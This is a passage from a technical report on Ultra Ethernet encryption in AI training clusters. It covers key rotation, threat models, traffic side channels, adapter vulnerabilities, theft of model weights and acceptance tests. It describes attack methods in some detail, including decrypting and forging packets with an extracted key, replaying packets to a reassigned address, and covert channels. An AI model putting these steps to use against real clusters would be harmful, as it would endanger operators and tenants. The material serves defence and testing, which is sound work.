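| Missed one rotation, transition still under way | None of the security error counters |
| Missed one rotation, transition over | `sdiXXInInvalidSa` |
| Missed two rotations | `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` |

An attacker can increase the same counters with forged packets, so the engineer should also compare M's settings with the manager's records. The manager should not retire the old key until every member has confirmed the new one. If a machine doesn't respond, the manager must either extend the transition or exclude that machine. It can't extend the transition indefinitely if the old key is being replaced because it was overused or stolen.

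When M comes back, it can't resume with key A. It has to contact the manager, which gives it the current key and epoch as if M were joining for the first time.

### Removing an endpoint

An endpoint that leaves a domain may still have the key, so deleting its name from the manager's records is not enough. The consortium lets the manager remove the endpoint either by rotating the key for the other endpoints or by creating a new domain without it and moving the others there.

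Rotation suits a running job because the SDI and the services bound to it stay the same. To remove one machine from domain 11, the manager has to deliver a new key, independent of the old one, to the other 499. The rotation procedure also allows members to derive their next key, but if they compute it from the old key and public information, the removed machine can compute it too.

The length of the transition depends on why the machine is leaving. A healthy machine that moves to another job poses little danger while the others finish the change. But if an attacker has extracted the old key from the machine, every receiver that still accepts that key will also accept forged packets. The manager should then retire the old key as soon as the new one is in place, even if some packets in transit are lost, because their senders will retransmit them under the new key.

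Creating a new domain takes more work. The manager needs another SDI, and the adapters need room for another database entry. A service gets its security bindings when the program opens it, so the job may have to reopen its services or restart from its last checkpoint. This method is more convenient when the failed machine forces the job to restart anyway.

In client-server mode, the manager can remove storage client A by advancing the epoch and giving new keys only to the other clients, but the server must then reject all earlier epochs. The server derives the key from the epoch in the packet, so if A keeps using its old key and old epoch, the server derives the same key and accepts the packet. If the server doesn't reject earlier epochs, the manager has to replace the domain key on the servers and deliver newly derived keys to all remaining clients.

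None of these methods takes back what the endpoint has already received. In direct or cluster mode, a removed member that keeps the old key can still decrypt recordings of any traffic the domain encrypted with that key.

### Deleting a domain

Once a job's processes have finished on every machine, the manager may remove the job's domain. The consortium doesn't prescribe the steps, but each adapter should stop accepting both association numbers and erase the keys in both slots. If a machine is switched off at that moment, its adapter needs to do the same before another customer uses the machine.

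The manager can later assign the SDI to another domain with a new random key. An adapter that missed the deletion would still have the old key under that SDI, and its packets would fail the new members' tag checks. Before reusing the SDI, the manager should therefore confirm that every former member has deleted its entry.

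## Which attacks job keys stop and which they do not

A domain key protects a job against attackers who don't have the key. An attacker who taps a cable gets only encrypted packets, but one who has taken over a member's adapter may also have the key.

### The consortium's threat model

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium describes its design as "zero trust", meaning that the endpoints don't rely on switches or anything else in the network between them. They do rely on parts of their own machines. The consortium divides each endpoint into three parts:

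| Part | What it does | What the consortium assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted entity (part of the adapter) | Stores keys, encrypts and decrypts | The attacker is not inside it |
| Privileged entity (another part of the adapter, and the kernel driver) | Assigns JobIDs and security bindings | The attacker has not compromised it |
| User entity (the program) | Sends and receives data | The attacker may control it |

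In this model, the attacker can observe, insert, delete, copy and change packets anywhere in the network. The attacker can also run programs that send data of the attacker's choice through the transport. The consortium excludes attacks on the driver and the privileged part of the adapter. It also assumes implementations contain no errors, and it leaves attestation, endpoint authentication and key distribution to implementers.

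These assumptions are ordinary for a network protocol, which can't repair a faulty chip, but they exclude the most damaging attacks from the model. The table below includes those attacks and assumes that each job has its own domain.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|
| Tapped cable or hostile switch | No job data | Nothing new, but some delivery modes accept replayed packets |
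| Another job on another machine | No job data | Nothing |
| Another job on the same machine | No job data, if the driver and adapter work correctly | Nothing, on the same condition |
| Rogue process inside the job | Its own data and any remote memory open to it | False data under its own JobID |
| Administrator of a member machine | Everything in that machine's ordinary memory, and remote memory open to its jobs | Packets from that machine, possibly under other JobIDs |
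| Compromised adapter | All traffic in its domains, if the attacker can extract the keys | Packets from any member |
| Compromised domain manager | All traffic in all of its domains | Packets from any member |

Even with encryption, an attacker who can do more than listen can slow or stop the job from any of these positions.

### A tapped cable or a hostile switch

Encryption is most effective against attackers in the network. A listener can't read the payload, and if a switch changes a packet, the tag check fails. If the tag covers the destination address, as it should, the switch can't redirect packets to another member either.

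The consortium notes that 256-bit keys are consistent with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's requirements for resisting quantum computers. This matters if someone records traffic now in the hope of decrypting it in ten or twenty years. However, the key length protects only the packets. If the domain manager delivers keys over a channel that a future quantum computer could break, someone who recorded that channel could then recover the domain key.

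A hostile switch can still drop packets. The endpoints retransmit them, but if the switch drops everything, the job stops. An attacker can also send junk packets until the receiver reaches its limit for failed tag checks. According to the consortium's threat table, the receiver then closes the affected delivery context, but according to its rules for the cipher, the receiver drops all packets in the domain. Dropping all packets in the domain gives an attacker a far more effective way to stop a job. Closing the affected context is hard, because the field that identifies it is encrypted and can't be trusted in a packet that fails its tag check.

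### Forged congestion marks

A hostile switch can also slow a job without dropping anything, by marking every packet to signal congestion, which makes senders slow down. The mark, called explicit congestion notification (ECN), is in the IP header. Switches have to be able to change this field, so the tag can't cover it, and the endpoints can't distinguish false marks from real ones.

The switch can also erase genuine marks, causing senders to overload a link, or it can change the field that sets a packet's priority. The consortium excludes both from its threat model.

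UET with encryption is still safer than RoCE against false congestion signals. In the storage attacks on RoCE, an administrator of any machine on the network could forge a congestion signal by guessing a queue pair number. UET carries the receiver's congestion report in an acknowledgement, which the security sublayer encrypts and authenticates, so the attacker has to be on the packet's path.

UET's congestion control also uses the marks to choose routes. A switch that marks every packet may drive traffic away, and one that erases marks may attract more traffic to observe. The first switch after an adapter is harder to avoid, because an adapter with a single cable has no other route.

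Operators may be able to detect crude tampering from round-trip times. With the recommended settings, a switch begins to mark packets when its queue holds 20% of the data that fits on an idle path. At 800 gigabits per second and a round trip of 10 microseconds, the path holds one megabyte. A genuine mark therefore implies a queue of at least 200 kilobytes, which delays a packet by at least 2 microseconds. Many marks without extra delay suggest a faulty or hostile switch, although a careful attacker could delay the packets too.

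Version 1.1 adds more detailed signals. Kerner describes a packet tag that carries congestion measurements from the most congested switch back to the sender. Switches write these values while the packet is in transit, so the sending adapter can't authenticate them in advance.

### What traffic patterns reveal

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that encryption can't hide addresses, packet lengths and timing, because the network needs them to deliver packets. It treats the resulting leaks as a by-product of efficient design, not a defect in the cipher. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium excludes side-channel attacks from its threat model, whether they use the encrypted data or the readable headers.

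In the GPT-3 example, someone who taps an accelerator's cable could count its bursts of traffic and infer that each pipeline stage has 16 layers. The addresses would show which machines form a stage, and the pauses would show how long each step takes. This exposes the design of the model and the training setup, but not the weights.

Researchers have measured much more serious leaks from encrypted chat services. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists several results:

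- Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of chatbots' responses and inferred the topic of 53%, using the lengths of tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces).
- An attack called Whisper Leak inferred the topics of prompts from packet sizes and timing across 28 models.
- AgentPrint recognised which AI agent had produced a recording of traffic, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.866.
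- A large benchmark identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy.

According to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), the observers in such attacks can work from the sizes, directions, timing and bursts of packets, so they don't have to break any encryption.

These figures don't carry over directly to a training cluster. A chat service sends one person's answer in small pieces, so the size of a packet can reveal the length of a word. In a bulk transfer, all UET packets except the last are the same size, and a training step mixes many examples. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of encrypted traffic inside a training cluster.

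Mixture-of-experts models may leak more, because each token's content determines which experts receive it. Suppose each expert has its own endpoint and each token takes up 14,336 bytes (7,168 two-byte values), or three and a half full packets. An observer who counts 350 packets of data from one endpoint to another can infer that about 100 tokens went to the receiving endpoint's expert.

*CipherGenome* (2026), a design for running a mixture-of-experts model on private genetic data, measured how much such counts reveal. The researchers took 1,024-token stretches of genomes from 16 groups of organisms and recorded how many tokens each expert received in each layer. A simple classifier then tried to name the group from 192 counts. They also tested two kinds of padding, which adds dummy data to disguise the counts:

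| Padding | Correct guesses | Data sent, relative to no padding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 1 |
| Every expert in a layer padded to the same count | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| Padding that doesn't depend on the data | No better than chance (6.25%) | 2.71 |

The counts came from the software that coordinates the experts, not from observed network traffic. A network observer would also have to account for retransmissions and batches that combine several users' requests. The risk is therefore greatest for an inference service that processes small batches, and much lower for training.

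Someone who knows which experts handled each token can learn far more. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reports that these choices reveal nearly as much as the text itself. The paper presents the result mainly as theory and does not explain how an attacker would obtain the choices. A tap on a UET cable gives totals for a batch, not a record for each token.

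Padding the exchange between experts to a common size would remove most of the signal, but it would add 38% more data, a large increase when the network already limits the speed of a job. An operator mainly concerned about taps can instead hide the addresses with MACsec, but this does not protect against a hostile switch.

### Switches that add up gradients

Version 1.1 introduces in-network collectives, in which switches perform operations such as allreduce for a group of endpoints. Each adapter sends its gradients to the switch once and gets the total back, so less data crosses the network. A switch that can't decrypt the packets can't add the gradients, because AES-GCM combines each packet with a different random-looking stream, and adding two encrypted packets produces nonsense.

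There are several ways round this, and each changes what the switch can do:

| Arrangement | What a hostile switch can do |
|---|---|
| The switch has the job's domain key | Read all the job's traffic that it can observe and impersonate any member |
| The switch belongs to a separate domain used only for reductions | Read and change the data in those reductions |
| The endpoints send reduction data unencrypted | The same, and anyone with a tap can read the data too |
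| The endpoints hide their numbers with masks that cancel out | Change the totals, but not read the numbers |
| The adapters or accelerators do the adding themselves | Neither, but the job loses the benefit of the switch |

As an example of masking, suppose three endpoints want to add 5, 7 and 2 modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. They use their shared key to derive three secret numbers for this reduction: 61, 38 and 90.

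1. The first endpoint sends 5 + 61 − 38 = 28.
2. The second sends 7 + 38 − 90 = −45, which is 55 modulo 100.
3. The third sends 2 + 90 = 92.
4. The switch adds 28, 55 and 92 and returns 75.
5. Each endpoint subtracts 61 and gets 14, the correct total.

The switch learns neither the inputs nor the result. However, the endpoints need new secret numbers for every reduction. They must also convert gradients to whole numbers, because rounding would prevent the masks from cancelling exactly. And if the switch returns 76 instead of 75, the endpoints calculate 15 and have no tag to expose the change. A hostile switch could corrupt a model's training this way.

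Switches have no keys in the version 1.0 threat model, so the model does not cover a switch that reads gradients. Operators should treat such a switch as a member of the job unless the vendor can show that it works on masked data. A laboratory that owns its switches may accept this. A customer in a rented cluster can keep the original protection by performing reductions at the endpoints.

### Another job on another machine

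An attacker who controls another job on another machine can send packets to the victim's adapter but doesn't have the key for the victim's domain, so forged packets fail the tag check. Guessing queue pair numbers and memory keys, as in the ReDMArk attacks, is no longer enough. This holds even if the attacker administers that machine, provided the two jobs are in different domains.

Job keys do not stop legitimate clients, which have valid keys, from using up a server's connections or flooding it with requests. Both are documented attacks on RDMA, so the consortium's claim that its security design allows "efficient prevention of all documented attacks" is too broad. To address exhausted resources, the consortium recommends that adapters limit what each source endpoint can use.

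Two jobs in separate domains can also communicate secretly. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020) demonstrates this with ordinary, permitted RDMA reads. The sender repeatedly reads addresses in one memory bank of a third machine to keep that bank busy. The receiver reads from the same bank, measures the delay, and interprets slow and fast replies as ones and zeros.

In the example cluster, a rogue process in tenant A's job could signal to a partner in tenant B's job this way if both are allowed to read memory on the same storage server. Encryption does not stop this because neither process breaks an access rule. The attack needs a willing participant in each job, so an attacker can use it to get data out but not to break in.

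### Another job on the same machine

In the storage attacks, IPsec didn't stop a local user because everyone behind an IP address shared one key. UET handles this case better because the driver binds each service to a domain. A process from another job can't choose the victim's domain, even though both jobs' keys are on the adapter they share.

Protection then depends entirely on the driver and the adapter, and adapters do have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField products. The attacker needs access to a virtual function, a slice of the adapter that an operator can assign to a virtual machine. The attacker may then be able to run code on the adapter by sending crafted input to its command interface. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

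Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same interface, with the same score. An attacker needs only low privileges to exploit it, and no other user has to do anything. On a shared machine, flaws like these could let one user take control of the adapter.

Neighbours can also slow each other down, as *Noisy Neighbor* showed with containers sharing an NVIDIA BlueField-3. The consortium's recommended limit applies per source endpoint rather than per job, so it doesn't help if two jobs use the same fabric endpoint.

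Shared hardware can also leak information through timing. An RDMA adapter caches details of recently used memory regions and fetches the rest from the host. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found a clear difference in response time between the two cases. All applications on the adapter share the cache, so one application could time its own requests to learn about another's activity. The paper presents a complete attack only as a possibility.

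*NVBleed* (Marquez, 2025) reports complete attacks on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. From timing and performance counters, the researchers could tell which of 18 scientific and deep learning applications was running. They also found leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud and built a covert channel that carried over 70 kilobits per second with a 4.78% error rate. At that speed, GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of weights would take about 15 months to transfer, but a 256-bit domain key would take about four milliseconds. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through UET, so UET's encryption couldn't have prevented these attacks.

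Operators can avoid most of these problems by giving each tenant whole machines.

### A rogue process inside the job

According to the consortium, there is "no security-level isolation between processes within the job or secure domain". A rogue process has a valid JobID, and the adapter encrypts its packets like any others.

A malicious process inside the job can't decrypt packets that other processes exchange, because the encryption keys stay in the adapter. To reach their memory remotely, it needs a memory key, but it may already have one if the program gives memory keys to all ranks or uses well-known ones.

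A rogue process can also corrupt the result by contributing false gradients to an allreduce, which gives every participant a wrong total. The packets still have valid tags, because a tag confirms that the data arrived as sent, not that it was correct. The training software has to prevent this, and could do so by, for example, rejecting gradients of an unusual size.

### An administrator on a member machine

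The kernel driver assigns JobIDs and security bindings, so an intruder who takes over the kernel is outside the consortium's threat model. Such an intruder can read plaintext in the machine's ordinary memory before encryption and after decryption. They can also bind their own program to any domain the machine belongs to and claim any JobID that the adapter doesn't check itself.

Domains to which the machine doesn't belong remain safe. In the machine's own domains, traffic between other members should also be safe as long as the intruder can't get the key, which depends on how the key reached the adapter. The consortium says that keys are stored only in the trusted part of the adapter, but it doesn't specify how they get there. If the driver receives keys unencrypted and passes them on, the intruder can capture the next key. The manager should encrypt each key so that only the adapter's trusted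 part can decrypt it.

The adapter must not return a key it has stored. The consortium's example programming interface has a function, `get_sdkdb`, that retrieves an entry from the key database, and the listed fields of an entry include both domain keys. The example isn't binding, but a vendor who copied it literally would let management software read the keys. Buyers should ask whether the key fields are write-only.

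An intruder may also be able to use a key without seeing it. Suppose the intruder records packets on their way to machine Y, then assigns Y's IP address to the compromised machine and sends it the recorded packets. The packets have valid tags, and their destination address now matches the compromised machine's. If that machine's adapter accepts the new address, it will decrypt the packets, and in some cases it may deliver the data to a program the intruder has prepared. The sequence number checks won't reliably prevent this, because this adapter has never received the packets before. The attack also requires network access, and an adapter can block it by refusing to let the host choose its address.

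Some adapters have their own processor and operating system, separate from the host's. If the operator moves the driver's role to that processor, an intruder with full control of the host can no longer choose JobIDs, change bindings or intercept keys.

The separation doesn't protect the job that runs on the compromised host, because the intruder can still read the job's memory and send packets in its name. The separate processor also has flaws. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports one that NVIDIA disclosed in July 2026. It affects the BlueField-3 software that presents virtual network devices to the host, and it could let an attacker write arbitrary data to unintended memory locations and run code. Its severity score is also 9.0. There seem to be no published measurements of how much a separate processor reduces the overall risk, but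 an intruder on the host at least has to find a second flaw.

With attestation, adapters must send signed evidence of their firmware before they receive a key, so the domain manager can refuse adapters whose firmware is altered or outdated. For example, Lutra Security lists versions of BlueField's general release before 46.3008 as vulnerable, so a manager could withhold keys from any adapter that reports one of them.

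Attestation can't detect an undiscovered flaw. It also describes the adapter at one moment, and an attacker may take over genuine firmware afterwards. The manager can ask for new evidence at every key change, which limits how long a compromised adapter keeps receiving keys, but only if the compromise is visible in the evidence. The host's kernel needs its own attestation because evidence about the adapter doesn't cover it.

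### A compromised adapter

If an attacker extracts the domain key from a single adapter, the whole domain loses its protection. To decrypt a recorded packet from any other member, the attacker does what a legitimate receiver would do:

1. Read the association number, the epoch, the packet counter and the sender's identifier from the packet's readable headers.
2. In direct mode, use the domain key and the nonce mask from the same database entry. In cluster mode, compute the sender's packet key and mask from the domain key and the values in the headers.
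3. Build the nonce and decrypt the packet.

In cluster mode, the attacker also needs the rekeying settings. These are not in the packet, but every member has them, so the attacker can get them from the same adapter.

To impersonate a member, the attacker puts that member's identifier and address into a packet, chooses a counter value the member hasn't used, and encrypts the packet with the matching key. The packet also needs a sequence number that fits an open delivery context, which the attacker can find by decrypting the member's recent packets. The receiver can't distinguish the forged packet from a genuine one.

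In client-server mode, the attacker has to compromise a server's adapter to do this, because clients don't have the domain key.

**Recorded traffic.** Many internet protocols have forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a long-term key can't decrypt sessions recorded earlier. They achieve this by agreeing on a temporary key for each session and then deleting it. UET's automatic rekeying looks similar but lacks this property, because the adapter computes every packet key from a domain key that it keeps. The way the domain key itself changes determines how much a thief can read:

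| Method of changing keys | Earlier traffic | Later traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rekeying only | Readable, back to the last change of domain key | Readable, until the next change of domain key |
| New domain key computed from the old one by a one-way function | Safe, if the adapter has erased the old key | Readable |
| New random domain key | Safe, if the adapter has erased the old key | Safe, if the thief can't obtain the new key |

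If the manager encrypts the new key under the old one, or under a permanent key that the thief took from the adapter at the same time, the thief can decrypt it. An attacker who still controls the adapter receives the new key along with the other members, so changing the key helps only once the compromised adapter is out of the domain.

Recording all of domain 11's traffic would be difficult, because at the GPT-3 example's rate its 500 endpoints together send 20 terabytes per second. But a thief could record only the weights, which some training systems split among machines and collect over the network at each step. A full set of GPT-3's weights amounts to less than nine seconds of one adapter's traffic.

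One defense of shared keys is that attackers shouldn't be able to extract them. In the consortium's architecture, all cryptographic operations happen in the trusted part of the adapter, which programs and drivers can't read. If a vendor implements this well, even an attacker who runs code on the adapter's general-purpose processor can't copy the key.

Known adapter flaws are a reason for caution. Besides the three critical ones already described, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) reports that a highly privileged attacker could run code on BlueField and ConnectX devices through their management interface. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* describes an authentication fault in BlueField's management interface that lets someone with local access change the configuration. *CVE-2024-0106 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an older flaw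 that allowed data tampering and a limited disclosure of information.

These advisories show that attackers can sometimes run code on an adapter, where the keys are, though none mentions stolen keys or concerns UET's encryption. Whether that code can read the keys depends on the chip's design, so a buyer should ask whether the adapter's firmware has access to them. If it doesn't, an attacker inside the adapter can still use it to encrypt and decrypt packets, but only until the operator disconnects it, whereas an attacker with a copied key can continue from anywhere.

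An attacker with physical access to an adapter may also be able to infer the key from the adapter's power consumption. The consortium says vendors should have their cryptographic hardware certified by an independent testing programme. NIST's programme, the example it gives, checks that an algorithm produces the right results, so certification doesn't show that the chip resists such attacks.

### A compromised domain manager

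The domain manager generates or distributes the keys for all its domains, so an attacker who controls it can copy them without extracting anything from an adapter. The attacker can also admit their own adapter to any of these domains, and the other members won't notice because their key databases don't list members.

A subtler attack makes nonces repeat by giving two endpoints the same identifier or issuing the same epoch twice. Someone reading the manager's records may mistake this for an ordinary fault.

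Changing the keys doesn't help while the attacker controls the manager that issues the new ones. The operator has to rebuild the manager first, then replace every domain key and check the identity of every member. The attacker can still decrypt any recorded traffic that was encrypted under the copied keys.

Operators can limit the damage by running a separate manager for each tenant. A tenant that doesn't trust the operator could run its own, provided the adapters accept keys from it and someone coordinates the SDIs so that no two domains share one. Combining the manager with the job launcher is convenient, but then anyone who breaks into the launcher also gets the keys. Operators can also compare the manager's list of members with the scheduler's list of machines, ideally on a system the manager can't modify.

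### Stealing model weights from inside a job

Suppose an intruder has placed malicious code in a software library that tenant A's training program uses. The code runs inside job A1, with JobID 101 and access to the gradient and storage domains. The intruder wants a copy of the model, which is the size of GPT-3.

Job keys don't prevent this theft. Each copy of the model is spread over 24 accelerators, with about 15 gigabytes of weights on each. The library is probably present in every process, so the malicious code can already read every piece from local memory. If it runs on only one machine, it can try to read other processes' memory remotely or request a checkpoint from the storage service. Either way, the receiving adapter accepts the request because it comes from a member of the domain with the right JobID. The reply is encrypted on the network, and the intruder's adapter decrypts it.

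The intruder then has to get 350 gigabytes out of the data center. This traffic normally leaves over TCP through the frontend network, which does not use UET. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes less than five minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second would extend it to nearly eight hours, giving the operator more time to notice. Such a limit would hinder this intruder more than any change to the domain's keys.

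The keys do confine the intruder to what job A1 can reach. Tenant B's weights are in another domain, and tenant B's checkpoints cross the network encrypted with other clients' keys. If the intruder had broken into a switch instead, they would have got no weights unless the switch took part in reductions or copied data that the job sent unencrypted.

An operator can use separate domains to protect the weights from machines that don't need them. For example, many training jobs have dedicated machines that download and clean text from the internet. These machines are likely targets because they handle untrusted files. If they belong to domain 11, the training domain, an intruder on one of them may be able to request weights from other machines. If they have their own domain for delivering training data, the intruder has no key for the traffic that carries the weights, and the training service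 rejects packets from that domain.

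## Checking that a product or cluster uses the protection

UET allows connections without encryption, so Pfister is wrong to say in *Ultra Ethernet is ready*, a news article about version 1.0, that every UET connection uses end-to-end encryption as standard. Every encrypted connection uses AES-GCM, the only cipher UET defines.

Protection can be missing because the adapter's maker left out the security sublayer, the operator didn't turn it on, or one service on a protected machine runs without it. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium wants adapters with the same feature set to communicate using whatever features they share. A job that includes one adapter without encryption can therefore run normally, but not all of its traffic will be encrypted.

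The kernel driver handles encryption without exposing it to libfabric, so the training program makes the same calls and gets the same results whether or not its traffic is encrypted. To find out whether encryption is on, an operator has to check the adapters and the network.

### How an unprotected packet gets in

A service is either protected or unprotected from the moment a program opens it, and UET has no procedure for switching to encryption later. If the provisioning system supplies no security bindings when the program opens the service, all of that service's packets go out unencrypted. Missing bindings are a more likely cause of exposed data than a missing key, because an adapter that lacks the key for a protected service must drop the packet.

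If a packet's type field doesn't mark it as protected, the receiving adapter skips the cipher and passes the packet unchanged to the packet delivery sublayer. It also leaves a flag, called `rx_auth` in the consortium's example interface, set to false.

An unprotected packet has no SDI, so the binding check must reject it if it is sent to a protected service. The flag doesn't reject unprotected packets, since they may be meant for a service that is supposed to be unprotected. A careless implementation might run the binding check only on packets that have an SDI and let all the others through.

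That mistake would undo most of the protection against forgery. An attacker on another machine could leave out the security header and so wouldn't need the domain key. The attacker would then face only the defenses of unencrypted RDMA, such as having to guess a memory key. The job's own traffic would still be encrypted, so a capture of that traffic would look normal.

### The two bypass counters

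Every adapter with the security sublayer must count the UET packets that bypass it. `inPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` counts incoming packets and `outPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` counts outgoing ones, despite the "Rx" in its name. PP stands for the port number. Ordinary TCP traffic doesn't affect either counter.

On a machine where every UET service should be protected, both counters should stay at zero. If the outgoing counter rises, the machine itself has an unprotected service. If only the incoming counter rises, the cause may be a misconfigured machine elsewhere or an attacker, because anyone who can reach the adapter can send it an unprotected packet.

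The counters cover a whole port, so on a machine that runs both kinds of service, they show that some traffic is unprotected but not which service sent it.

A zero can also mislead, since the traffic may have left through another port, so the operator should also check that the count of protected packets rises. In the GPT-3 example, each accelerator sends 422,400 full packets per pass. If the job runs in domain 11, `sdi11OutAuthPkts` should rise by at least that number per pass on each accelerator's adapter.

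### What manufacturers offer

Rambus has announced two hardware designs for the security sublayer, both for speeds of up to 1.6 terabits per second, five times what an accelerator needs in the GPT-3 example. The smaller design, UET-TSS-IP-69, processes packets and derives keys, and is for chip makers who already have their own circuits for classifying packets and storing policies. The larger one, UET-TSS-IP-369, contains the smaller one and is the design with the built-in key database.

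Rambus' *UET-TSS-IP-69 Product Brief* claims support for all features of the sublayer, which should include direct, cluster and client-server keys. A buyer can confirm that a finished adapter supports all three by checking that its `kdfModes` value is 111.

Chip makers license both designs and build them into their own products, so an operator can't plug either one into a server. Rambus expects to see the designs in network adapters and later in storage controllers, but its announcement doesn't name any adapter that contains them. The rest of the chip also matters because, according to Rambus, the smaller design marks packets it can't process for dropping, and other circuits have to act on the mark.

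It is unclear which adapters on sale in late 2026 include the security sublayer, which key modes they support, or whether any large operator uses the sublayer in production. A buyer should assume an adapter can't encrypt UET traffic unless its maker confirms in writing that the shipping hardware and firmware can.

The wording of that confirmation matters because "encryption at line rate" on a data sheet may refer to IPsec or MACsec. Rambus expects some adapters to support only UET and others to support RoCE as well, with IPsec and perhaps MACsec for the RoCE traffic. UET's security sublayer is compatible with neither protocol, so an adapter with a fast IPsec engine may not support it.

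### Measuring the cost of encryption

The figure of 1.6 terabits per second comes from a manufacturer and describes a chip design. It is not established how much encryption reduces throughput or adds latency on a finished adapter, so operators should measure both themselves.

As a starting point, the draft standard *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compare UET with RoCE on the same network. To measure throughput, the tester searches for the highest sustainable rate, holding each rate tried for at least 60 seconds. To measure latency, the tester repeats each run at least 20 times and reports the average latency and the latency of the slowest 1% and 0.1% of packets.

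Calabria and colleagues' throughput and latency tests for UET vary the delivery mode and the number of delivery contexts, but not encryption. The device under test is the network of switches and cables, whereas UET encryption takes place in the adapters. They ask testers to name the adapter and its UET feature set, but encryption is optional in every feature set, so readers can't tell from this whether it was on.

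An operator can adapt the method by running each test twice, once with a protected service and once with an unprotected one. Some loss is unavoidable because protected packets are longer. The table assumes IPv4, UDP, an SSI and the standard 44-byte semantic header, and it includes Ethernet framing:

| Payload per packet | Throughput loss from longer packets |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 14% |
| 256 bytes | 7.7% |
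| 1,024 bytes | 2.7% |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.8% |

If the loss is much greater, the cipher or the key derivation is probably slowing the adapter down. In cluster mode, a test between two machines may not show a slowdown from key derivation, because the receiver can cache the one key it needs. A better test has many machines sending to one receiver. The draft already includes such a test for congestion, with up to 64 senders.

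### Compliance and reference code

It is also unclear what the consortium's compliance programme tests in the security sublayer. An adapter can comply without the sublayer, so a buyer still has to ask whether a compliance claim covers encryption.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium also publishes reference code, including `test_uec_kdf.c`, which produces the four key derivation examples in the specification. The consortium verified those examples with test vectors from NIST's validation programme for the same type of function, cipher and output length. The same part of the repository contains a reference for packet encryption, which an engineer can use to decrypt a captured test packet.

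This code can show whether an adapter calculates keys and encrypts packets correctly. The derivation examples don't show whether it rejects packets from the wrong domain or handles a restart safely. Both behaviors depend on the adapter, its driver and the domain manager together, so the operator has to test them in the actual cluster.

### Preparing an acceptance test

The following six tests use two of tenant A's machines, P and Q, before the training job starts. Both belong to domain 11, which uses cluster mode and SSIs. A switch port copies the traffic between them to a recorder. The domain has a temporary key because the testers need to know it.

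P first writes a recognisable pattern, such as a repeated sentence, into a buffer on Q through a protected service. This write has to succeed, because otherwise a later rejection might have some other cause, such as a wrong memory key. The testers record all security counters before and after each test.

### Test 1: derivation vectors

The adapter's maker runs the consortium's four examples on the hardware and supplies the results. All four use the same domain key, epoch and packet counter. These are the expected values:

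| Example | Address | Packet key begins | Nonce mask begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster, IPv4 | 192.168.42.1 | `151b4ddb` | `a7c6992c` |
| Cluster, IPv6 | 2001:cb0::fc0:0:0:abc | `55d1ee86` | `9c96a575` |
| Server, IPv4 | 192.168.42.1 | `245e67ab` | `02d5ee33` |
| Server, IPv6 | 2001:cb0::fc0:0:0:abc | `b59002ad` | `209a3d29` |

If the first key begins with `d8f18aac`, the adapter has swapped the two halves of the key.

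An operator can't easily reproduce these examples with live traffic because they use a packet counter value that an adapter sending at 800 gigabits per second would take about two months to reach. The testers can instead record one of P's packets and give the reference software the temporary domain key. The software should derive the packet key from the values in the header and recover the pattern.

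### Test 2: a capture on the wire

P sends the pattern twice through the protected service, and once through an unprotected service to an unprotected buffer. The recorder looks for UDP packets sent to port 4793, which UET uses.

The pattern should be visible in the unprotected transfer, which proves that the recorder works. It should not appear in the protected transfers, and the two encrypted copies should differ. Each protected packet should carry SDI 11 and a higher packet counter than the packet sent before it, though packets may reach the recorder out of order.

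The testers should also check where encryption begins. With an SSI, everything after the first 16 bytes of the UET header should look random. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's rules for the security sublayer give the cipher offset, Coff, in two-byte units, but its table of driver parameters uses four-byte units. The release notes for version 1.0.3 list no change to that table. If the operator enters 8 and the driver reads it in four-byte units, encryption begins after 32 bytes instead of 16, and the whole delivery header stays readable. Two adapters with the same fault would still communicate without errors, so only a capture would reveal it.

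### Test 3: a packet from the wrong domain

The domain manager creates temporary domain 40 with P and Q as members and allows job 101 to use it. Q's gradient service still accepts only domain 11. P then repeats the successful write, this time under domain 40.

Q should find the tag valid but reject the packet at the binding check. Its counters `sdi40InAuthPkts` and `sdi40InBindingFailurePkts` should both rise, and the buffer should not change. P should receive no error message, and its request should eventually time out.

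A second attempt tests the sending side. A process on P tries to use domain 40 with a JobID that the manager has not allowed there. The consortium requires the sending adapter to enforce this pairing, so the recorder should see no such packet. Enforcement at the sender is important because the receiver doesn't check the pairing.

### Test 4: an unprotected packet to a protected service

P now sends the same write from an unprotected service, with the right JobID, address and memory key. Only the security header is missing.

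P's outgoing bypass counter and Q's incoming one should rise, and Q's buffer should not change. Q should also report a binding failure. But the adapter counts these failures separately for each domain and the packet doesn't specify one, so the testers should ask the maker where the adapter records this failure.

The buffer is the decisive evidence because Q may acknowledge a packet before it finishes the binding check, so an acknowledgement on the wire doesn't mean that the write succeeded. If the pattern appears in the buffer, the operator should not accept the adapter, however well it did in the other tests.

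Genuine traffic should continue between P and Q during tests 3 and 4 so that testers can check that rejected packets don't interrupt protected traffic for the same job. An interruption could happen because a rejected message eventually causes its delivery context to close, and the libfabric values used to choose a context include the JobID and both addresses but not the SDI.

### Test 5: a key rotation under load

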